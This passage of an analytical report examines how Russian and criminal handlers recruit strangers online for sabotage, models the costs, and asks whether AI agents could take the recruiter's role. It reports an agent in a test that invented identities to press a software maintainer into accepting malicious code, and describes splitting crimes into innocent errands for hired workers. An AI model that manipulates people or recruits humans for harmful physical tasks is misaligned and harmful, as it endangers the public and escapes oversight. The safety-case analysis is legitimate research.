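| Known recruit, difficult attack | 50% | 80% | 25% | $10,000 | 10 | $10,400 | 0.3 |

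In the easy case, 99 out of 100 approaches fail, but the principal spends only $4,000 to find the one person who succeeds, and nothing more if it then refuses to pay that person. Most approaches fail early, when someone stops replying, and each of these failures costs about $40. If a recruit makes an attempt and police arrest him, the principal spends an average of only $1,600 on conversations to find another person who will try.

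The recruit's position is much worse. Someone who attempts the easy arson has a 40 per cent chance of success, and if handlers pay half the people who succeed, the average payment is $300. If the chance of arrest is one in two and the sentence is five years, the average time in prison is two and a half years. Real sentences can be longer. In May 2026 a court in Cherkasy, Ukraine, gave two men 15 years each for burning a railway relay station and two soldiers' cars.

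The calculation leaves out the principal's fixed costs, such as officers' salaries, and any diplomatic penalties. It also ignores the harm that some reports do to the recruiter. In the easy example, an approach is three times as likely to lead to a report as to a successful attack, so the police will usually hear about the recruiter before an attack succeeds. A report that contains only a nickname may achieve little, but police can use it to contact the recruiter, who has no good way to tell a detective from a jobseeker. Every false applicant also takes up the recruiter's time, as Vot Tak's reporter did for several days.

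### The railway explosion of November 2025

Judging by the illustrative numbers, a principal has more to gain from using known people when the task is difficult. An explosion in Poland is some evidence that Russia uses known people for such tasks. On a weekend in November 2025, explosives went off under a freight train on the line between Warsaw and Lublin, which carries supplies to Ukraine. Elsewhere on the line, a train with almost 500 people aboard stopped suddenly at a damaged section. Nobody was hurt. According to ICCT, three Ukrainians entered Poland specifically to carry out the attack and returned to Belarus immediately afterwards. RUSI reported Polish officials as saying that two suspects had fled there and that police had detained several other people.

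A Ukrainian court had already convicted one of the men, Yevgeny Ivanov, in his absence of plotting with Russian military intelligence (the GRU) to attack home improvement stores, a café and a drone factory. He was not a stranger who had just answered an advert. Ukraine's security service says he worked for Yury Sizov, a GRU officer. Poland's interior minister said Ivanov could enter the country because Ukraine had not told Polish officials about the conviction. Ukraine's security service replied that it cooperates closely with its allies.

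By contrast, the handler of the 2023 camera network, Andriy, offered $10,000 for derailing a train on the same supply routes, but no recruit is known to have tried. Other cases also suggest that principals rely on people they know for the harder work. The GRU allegedly used Yaroslav Mikhailov, an experienced smuggler, to coordinate the parcel fires, and he gave Šuranovas a second chance to post the parcels. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, told Shields that Moscow intends to gradually build up such people's skills for more ambitious operations. IISS places a growing group of "semi-skilled proxies", some of whom use improvised explosives, between the mass of untrained recruits and Russia's own officers.

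There are many exceptions. Privet Bot offered a stranger a murder job in their first conversation, and teenagers in Ukraine built bombs for handlers they had never met. Foxtrot sent Johannes Natland to kill someone in Britain without any known trial job, though it could supply him with guns. Handlers evidently ask anyone who might accept to commit serious crimes. The railway case is better evidence about who can carry out an attack that needs planning, a border crossing and a quick escape.

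It is still only one case, and it may be misleading. Investigators can identify a man with a conviction more easily than someone they have never heard of, so difficult attacks by unknown people may remain unsolved. Ivanov's record also didn't show much skill, because at least one of his earlier plots had failed. Using him again had a drawback for the GRU too, because Ukraine's security service could name the officer it believed he worked for, whereas detectives found only the name "El Money" on Lavrynovych's phone.

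### How plots come to light

Ordinary recruits are difficult to spot beforehand. Unlike professional spies, they leave few traces and are outside the networks that security services normally watch, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya of a *Politico* interview with Youssef Ait Daoud, who leads a new Dutch police unit against espionage. The profile of attackers can also change. An Estonian prosecutor told the AP that attackers in Estonia used to be locals whom police mostly knew, but within about a year had become foreigners they didn't know.

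Some of the most valuable leads have come from the public. A passer-by noticed the camera that exposed the Polish network, and thousands of Ukrainians have reported recruiters through an official chatbot. An alert police officer can make a similar difference. The AP reported that a trainee detective in London flagged the Leyton warehouse fire as suspicious after noticing that the warehouse belonged to Ukrainians and held communications equipment used by the military.

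Once police have a suspect, they usually learn more from the suspect's phone. Earl's phone contained his conversations with the Wagner accounts, and several Ukrainian bomb-makers still had their handlers' messages on theirs. Recruits need a phone to receive instructions and to send the proof that gets them paid, which can also be used to convict them.

Security cameras help identify people after the event. In January 2025 a Moldovan man set fire to a Ukrainian restaurant in Estonia, and video showed him running away with his arm on fire. He and an accomplice travelled through three more countries before police caught them in Italy. In Paris, surveillance footage showed a man putting pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe.

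Payments can reveal links between people who have never met. A blockchain analyst at RUSI's workshop described three saboteurs in Europe who had each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker's wallet. Anyone else paid from that wallet would be worth investigating, possibly before they carried out an attack. Tracing a payment back to whoever ordered the work is harder. A Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 for scouting in Poland, and analysts could not establish who had originally sent it.

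Most of this evidence leads investigators to the recruits. In the Russian cases from Poland, London, Vilnius and Šiauliai, none of the handlers has appeared in court. Prosecutors have charged some and issued warrants for others, but the suspects are in Russia or other places where they are hard to reach. Criminal organisers are somewhat more exposed to arrest, though instigators made up only six of the 193 arrests in the first six months of Europol's task force on hired violence.

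A state or criminal group that puts an organiser closer to the target takes a bigger risk. The Insider reported that in autumn 2026 German police arrested a Turkish man suspected of organising an arson attack on a Starlink station in Poland, and that Turkey detained 85 members of a gang it linked to the fire. Poland blames Russian intelligence for the attack.

### Whether warnings and sentences deter recruits

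A warning campaign can make people less likely to accept an offer or more likely to report it. In the illustrative example, halving the acceptance rate nearly doubles the cost of an easy arson and doubles the reports per success. But recruiters can respond by posting more adverts, lying about the job or using blackmail. Participants in RUSI's workshop thought that light penalties weaken deterrence for people who want quick money. Heavier penalties deter recruits only if they know about them and expect to be caught. Lavrynovych told an acquaintance that in England "no one cares".

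Recorded plots in Europe fell in 2025, but Europe's response may not have been the reason. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported only four acts or attempts in the first half of the year and said that Western efforts probably deserved some of the credit, though this was difficult to prove. The AP's count of arson and explosives plots also fell, from 26 in 2024 to six by December 2025. Intelligence officials told the AP that Moscow had probably paused the campaign to win favour with Donald Trump's new administration, and that it had since resumed at full pace.

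The fall may also have been smaller than it first appeared. ICCT later found eight more incidents from early 2025. IISS, which uses a broader definition, recorded a wave of 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025, part of the period that the AP's officials described as calm. In the year to September 2026, IISS's count of arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and its count of explosives incidents from four to 11. If warnings and arrests did discourage recruits in 2025, the effect did not last or was too weak to stop a renewed campaign.

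Experience in individual countries is no more conclusive. Poland increased its penalties for espionage in August 2023 and remains the most frequent target in ICCT's data, with 31 incidents. Ukraine has long sentences, school visits and a reporting chatbot, yet more than half of the crimes it has documented since 2023 took place in 2025. Both countries might have suffered more attacks without these measures. They adopted the measures because they were already under attack, so comparing them with countries that face fewer attacks would be misleading.

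Prices might be a better indication of whether deterrence works, because recruiters should have to offer more if fewer people are willing to take the jobs. Andriy's group offered $200 to $400 for a fire in Poland in 2023, whereas Vot Tak's reporters heard offers of up to $3,000 there in 2026. That increase would be consistent with successful deterrence, but the later targets may have been harder, and a recruiter who doesn't intend to pay can promise any sum. Researchers would need to know what recruits actually received for similar jobs over several years.

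### What the campaign has achieved

Many European officials consider the campaign a bargain for Moscow. The head of one large intelligence service told the AP that investigations into Russian interference now take up as much of the agency's time as terrorism. After the railway explosion, Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure. The parcel fires led cargo companies and aviation authorities to tighten their procedures. Kinga Redlowska, a specialist in illicit finance, argues in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks help Russia. Participants in the institute's Warsaw workshop made the same argument.

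The case against this view is that Russia wanted to do much more than keep detectives busy. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an IISS report by Edwards and Seidenstein, says that Russia aimed to destabilise governments and undermine support for Ukraine but had so far failed in its primary aim. In November 2026 the institute similarly concluded that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid and that European defence spending had risen by about 12 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Poland closed the last Russian consulate on its territory after the railway attack, and prosecutors in the Baltic states have formed joint teams. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that criminals were unreliable and that the authorities could usually catch them "pretty effectively".

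There is good evidence that sabotage has failed to reduce aid to Ukraine, but it is harder to establish that it has strengthened support for the country. The war itself gave European governments a much larger reason to rearm, and they might have spent just as much without the sabotage. Some attacks may also have succeeded in ways that aid figures don't measure. Most of the people Poland detained for sabotage between 2023 and 2025 may not have cared about politics, but many were Ukrainian, and participants in RUSI's workshop believed that Russia hoped to turn Poles against refugees.

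The argument that failed attacks also help Russia needs some limits. If completed and foiled arson attacks both count as proof that the campaign works, no result could count against the claim. The extra work for police is real and measurable, but officials often say that an attack spread fear without showing that it did. A shop fire that everyone blamed on gardening chemicals tied up few counter-terrorism officers and frightened few people.

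The available evidence suggests that the campaign is cheap and ties up European security resources, but has not achieved its main political aim. That may be enough for Moscow to continue. IISS found that European governments had yet to make sabotage less attractive to the Kremlin, and Moscow can keep trying for a long time because it loses so little from each failure.

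## Whether an AI system could take the recruiter's place

Handlers such as Andriy and El Money sent messages, looked at photographs and promised money, while people they never met set the fires and installed the cameras. Software can also send messages and payments, so these cases bear on a common argument that AI systems are safe because they cannot act in the physical world.

### The argument that AI has no body

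An inability argument is a case that an AI system is safe because it is unable to cause a given harm, even with every restriction removed. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe even unguarded. The diamond is also safe if the robber is in jail, but that is a control argument because it depends on the jail.

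To build such an argument, developers have a team of testers list the ways the system, or a person using it, could cause the harm. For each one, the testers design a proxy task, a safe exercise that any system capable of the real thing could also complete. They then train the system on the task and see whether it still fails. One suggested task is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The testers need to be about as good at thinking up harmful strategies as the system and its users are, because they won't test for a strategy they left off the list.

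Testers who assume that a system without a body cannot get physical things done could easily leave out strategies that rely on hired people. According to Krook's legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), earlier research generally makes that assumption or expects physical tasks to wait for advanced robots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside organisations and human operators. This is obviously true of human employers, but the experiments it cites show language models, programs that generate text, using software tools rather than directing people. The recruitment cases show how far someone can get by directing strangers from a distance, although the handlers in them were human.

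### AI agents that hire people

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools, already hire people openly. Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock and commissioned a muralist. It advertised for staff on the jobs site Indeed and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, Good Morning America reported. It hired two full-time workers. At Andon Labs' café, another agent wrote the advert, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

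Luna had a good deal of support from Andon Labs, which is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna also made mistakes that a human manager would be unlikely to make. The OECD's machine-written summary *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop. When one employee performed badly, Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging training before recommending dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A co-founder said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

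Agents have also tried to influence strangers without being told to. In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned acts in 10 of 122 test runs, in which the agents had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off.

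### The handler's work, function by function

The recruitment cases show which parts of a handler's work need only messages and which have depended on something more.

| Function | Done by message | Supplied by a state, a criminal market or an old friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Telegram adverts in Poland | Baburov's navy friends, who moved the parcel |
| Conversation | El Money's seven months of messages to Lavrynovych | Kovacs's second trip, made for his son's godfather |
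| Choosing targets | A satellite image sent to Murillo in Romania | GRU officers, who allegedly set the targets for the parcels |
| Money | Telephone fraudsters in Russia, who robbed their arsonists first | Cash that Foxtrot arranged for Natland in England |
| Materials | Petrol in Leyton and cameras in Poland, which recruits obtained themselves | Natland's guns and the parcels' incendiary devices |
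| Checking proof | The live stream from Leyton | The woman allegedly sent to inspect the damage in Šiauliai |
| Replacing those who fail | New parcel forwarders, hired through adverts | Katser, an old shipmate, when Kovacs was hurt |
| Safety from arrest | The nickname "El Money", which was all Lavrynovych knew | Russia, which is unlikely to extradite Romagoza |

Finding people, talking to them, checking their work and replacing them are the easiest functions to hand to software. A distant stranger did each of these with just a phone or a computer in at least one case. Friends and inspectors made some of the work more reliable, but they were not always necessary.

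Choosing a target is harder to classify. Sending a map is simple, and Privet Bot even told undercover reporters posing as a recruit to suggest their own targets. But somebody first has to want an attack and decide what it should achieve. In the Russian cases, the principal did this and the handler passed the decision on.

Recruits can buy petrol or cameras in an ordinary shop, but Natland's guns and the parcel devices had to come from someone else. Recruits can make some weapons themselves. Teenagers in Ukraine built bombs for handlers they had never met.

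Distance alone gives a handler limited protection. A Norwegian court convicted Generalen, who had hired Natland online. The Russian handlers are safer mainly because their government will not hand them over. An AI agent cannot go to prison, but it runs on computers that somebody owns and needs accounts that companies can close. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing, although the activity had begun three days earlier.

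Money, special materials and protection from arrest mostly come from the principal, not the handler. Replacing a state's human handler with an AI system is therefore a much smaller step than replacing the state as well. If the system replaced only the handler, it would talk to recruits while officers still chose the targets and provided the money. An AI system acting for no human principal would have to obtain the money, materials and protection itself.

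### The case that the work would transfer

Recruits knew very little about their handlers. Lavrynovych knew El Money only by that nickname, and the Polish recruits never learned Andriy's real name. If a program had written the same messages and sent the same cryptocurrency, the recruits would have had little chance of noticing and no obvious reason to behave differently.

A program could also work faster than a human recruiter, because it can hold many conversations at once and in many languages. It can remember what each recruit has done, so it could offer harder jobs to those who had proved reliable, as Andriy did.

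The principal might even be able to earn the money for the work remotely. North Korean programmers paid their American laptop hosts out of wages from remote jobs. An AI system that could hold such a job would have an income, but it would also need an identity and a bank account, which the North Koreans obtained from other people.

Krook adds that many of the people hired would not need to be criminals. An AI agent could divide a crime into errands that are each legal and give them to different workers on freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. A worker who saw only one errand would have nothing suspicious to refuse or report. In one hypothetical, people help prepare a terrorist attack by renting storage space or buying tickets to a sporting event, and none of them knows what the others are doing.

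The law generally protects such a worker as an "innocent agent" and holds the person behind the crime responsible. Krook cites an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder. If an AI agent takes the husband's place, there may be nobody to convict, because the law does not regard software as a person that can intend a crime.

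Krook tests this idea on five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker. Of the 20 possible findings of liability, Krook judges liability to be clear in one, dependent on matters such as knowledge or negligence in ten, and absent in nine. These totals make the legal gap look wider than it is, because five of the 20 concern the AI agent, which the courts could not convict in any scenario. The gap is most serious when a user asks for something lawful, such as making money, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user and the developer did not intend the crime, and the workers may not have known about it.

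Real cases support part of the argument. Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, the Uber driver in Ohio, and the delivery worker in Kamianets-Podilskyi both helped with crimes they knew nothing about. But other people involved did know. A student had built the bomb, and a fraudster was on the phone to the man who shot Toland-Hall. In Krook's example of a bank robbery, hired workers rent and drive the van, but the user still has to rob the bank. Dividing a crime into innocent errands can therefore reduce the number of willing criminals a principal needs, but usually not to zero.

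### What 303 task offers show

RentAHuman.ai, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people paid tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 offers that were publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 of them (32.7 per cent) had come through connections designed for software rather than through the ordinary website.

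This does not prove that an AI system decided to post the offers, because a person can use the same connections. But some of the accounts look automated. One posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. Other offers told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a program is more likely to make than a person. The true share of automated offers could also be higher than a third, since software can operate an ordinary website too.

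The median price was $25 per worker, after the researchers excluded two joke offers of about a million dollars. They read every offer independently, then compared their judgements and sorted the abusive offers into six classes.

| Class | Offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | Photographing a glacier with location data |
| Creating accounts for other people | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
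| Manipulating social media | 5 | Following a page for $1 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Help with login codes | 1 | An offer of $60 for assistance |

The classes add up to 35 offers, but the researchers count 51 abusive offers elsewhere in the study. Some of these were probably harmless, such as a request to phone a public library and check its opening hours, and another to hand a man a cold drink outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Such errands show what tasks software could be used to give strangers, but they are not evidence of crime. The job interviews are more worrying, because North Korean workers pay Americans for the same service. None of the classes involves arson or violence.

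The offers had places for 12,049 workers and drew at least 29,953 applications, but posters filled only 0.8 to 2.4 per cent of the places, depending on which of the study's figures is correct. Only 14 offers required someone to be at a particular location, or about 25 if the study's percentage is right. One of the researchers completed a task by following an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. The study is good evidence that software can advertise to willing strangers, but much weaker evidence that it can get physical work done.

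### Language models in long conversations

A handler also has to keep a recruit's trust for weeks or months. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on this. It studies romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters build a friendship or romance by text and then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment.

The researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was a program built on language models. Both partners followed the same general plan, based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent (about ten people) installed it when the program asked, and 18 per cent (about four) when the human did.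 They also reported significantly more trust in the program than in the human, and some described the program as a good listener.

The sample was small and came mainly from a university and its contacts. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better. The program recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas most people who see a recruiter's advert can ignore it. Someone who will install an app for a new friend may still refuse to burn a car. On the other hand, the program used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were well behind the best models by late 2026.

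Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff held scripted conversations of the kind a program might take over. But nobody described a fully automated scam. Senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money, and insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than access to the models.

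The court records, datasets and press investigations of the Russian, Iranian and gang cases do not document a handler using a language model to recruit people for physical tasks. This is only weak evidence that none has. Detectives usually get the recruit's phone but not the handler's computer, and a message looks the same whether a person or a model drafted it. The thousands of nearly identical adverts on Telegram suggest automated posting, but copying an advert does not require a language model.

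### The case against

Russian handlers could continue after failures because a state covered their losses and protected them from foreign courts. An AI system without such a backer would have to keep its money, accounts and computers while police and companies tried to take them away. The North Korean scheme partly paid for itself, but it also had a state's backing. Andon Labs gave Luna a shop, a budget and a legal employer, so Luna's success in hiring staff is weak evidence of what an agent could do without that support.

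Most of the jobs were also simple. Recruits burned, filmed or carried things, and when a job was harder the principal often turned to people it already knew. None of these cases shows strangers doing skilled laboratory or engineering work for someone they had met only online. The nearest examples are the Ukrainian teenagers who built bombs by following a handler's instructions, and the freelance programmers whom North Korean workers hired for skilled work that wasn't physical. However, the principals mostly wanted things burned or filmed, so they may never have tried to hire strangers for anything more demanding.

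Even simple jobs often failed. Lavrynovych's cameraman ran away, and Šuranovas could not find a flat. A botched attack may still help a principal that wants to frighten people or occupy the police, but not one whose plan needs every step to work. If each of ten errands has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed the first time is only about 11 per cent. Repeating the failed steps can rescue the plan, as it did with the parcels, but that takes time and brings in more people who could talk to the police.

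This is also a problem for Krook's argument. Dividing a crime into smaller errands makes each one look more innocent, but it creates more handovers between people who do not know the plan, any of whom may leave the package in an unlocked car, as Kovacs did.

Commercial models may also refuse to help, because developers train them to reject criminal requests, but this safeguard is unreliable. Krook cites tests in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks, and eight out of ten chatbots helped them in more than half of their responses.

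### Cheaper approaches and more police reports

The cost formula for remote recruitment is k/(abc) + w, where k is the cost of approaching one person. Cheaper conversation lowers k but doesn't change the recruit's fee or the chance of success. Suppose software cuts k from $40 to 40 cents and everything else in the earlier illustrative example stays the same.

| Situation | Cost per success at $40 an approach | Cost per success at $0.40 an approach | Reports per success | Chance of a success before the first report |
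|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, easy arson | $5,500 | $1,540 | 3 | 25% |
| Stranger, difficult attack | $50,000 | $10,400 | 30 | 3% |
| Known recruit, difficult attack | $10,400 | $10,004 | 0.3 | 77% |

At 40 cents an approach, using a stranger for a difficult attack costs almost the same as using a known recruit. The risk of exposure remains, because the number of reports per success does not depend on what an approach costs. The last column is the chance of a success divided by the combined chance of a success or a report. This calculation treats the two as alternatives and ignores the time an attack takes, so it probably overstates the recruiter's chances.

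More approaches would produce more reports. A recruiter with $4,000 to spend on conversations could approach 10,000 people instead of 100. On these numbers, there would be 100 successful arsons instead of one, and 300 reports instead of three. In practice, the recruiter would probably run out of willing people first, and the police and Telegram would be unlikely to ignore hundreds of reports about similar offers. They could warn the public or close the accounts without identifying the principal.

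A program that persuaded more strangers would lead to fewer reports per success. In the scam experiment, people complied with the program about two and a half times as often as with the human. If the share of strangers who accept an easy arson job rose by the same factor, from 5 to 12.5 per cent, reports per success would fall from 3 to 1.2. Nobody has shown that persuasion would work so well for a serious crime, but the calculation suggests that police should worry more about software that persuades better than about software that only makes conversation cheaper.

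False applicants, one of the defences against recruiters, would also be less effective if a program did the talking, because each conversation would cost the recruiter almost nothing. But police could use software to pose as applicants too, and a recruiter who hires strangers would still have to tell some of them what the job was.

### What this means for inability arguments

Recruiters have had buildings burned and cameras installed without going near the targets, so an AI system's lack of a body does not show that it is unable to cause physical harm. Testers therefore need to find out whether the system can recruit, instruct, pay and supervise people to act for it. They can do this safely by having it hire someone for a harmless errand, which requires many of the same abilities. Luna's record suggests that some agents would already pass the easier tests.

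A developer might instead argue that the system could not recruit anyone because it has no money or messaging account. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that such arguments become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could acquire the missing resources without its operator intending it. If the developer is deliberately withholding these resources, the claim is a control argument, because it relies on the developer's restrictions rather than the system's inability. A model that refuses to recruit an arsonist may be trustworthy, but its refusal does not show that it is unable to recruit one.

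Other inability arguments do not depend on the system's lack of a body. A system may not know how to make a particular weapon, and the recruitment cases give no reason to think that hired strangers would supply the missing expertise. Google DeepMind has made an inability argument about scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developers do not share. This argument concerns abilities such as stealth, not physical ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether the company used the argument when it decided to release its Gemini 2.5 model.

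Even a well-designed argument that an AI system cannot recruit people would be difficult to prove. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected such inability arguments to suit early systems but to become less important as abilities grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. If a system fails a recruitment test, it may be unable to recruit people, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring out the ability.

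An AI system that could recruit people would not necessarily do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a loss of human control requires both dangerous abilities and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. That tendency matters less when a person directs the system. A state that already employs handlers could give the conversations to a language model while still supplying the targets, money and sanctuary itself. A test of what the model can do alone would miss that danger.
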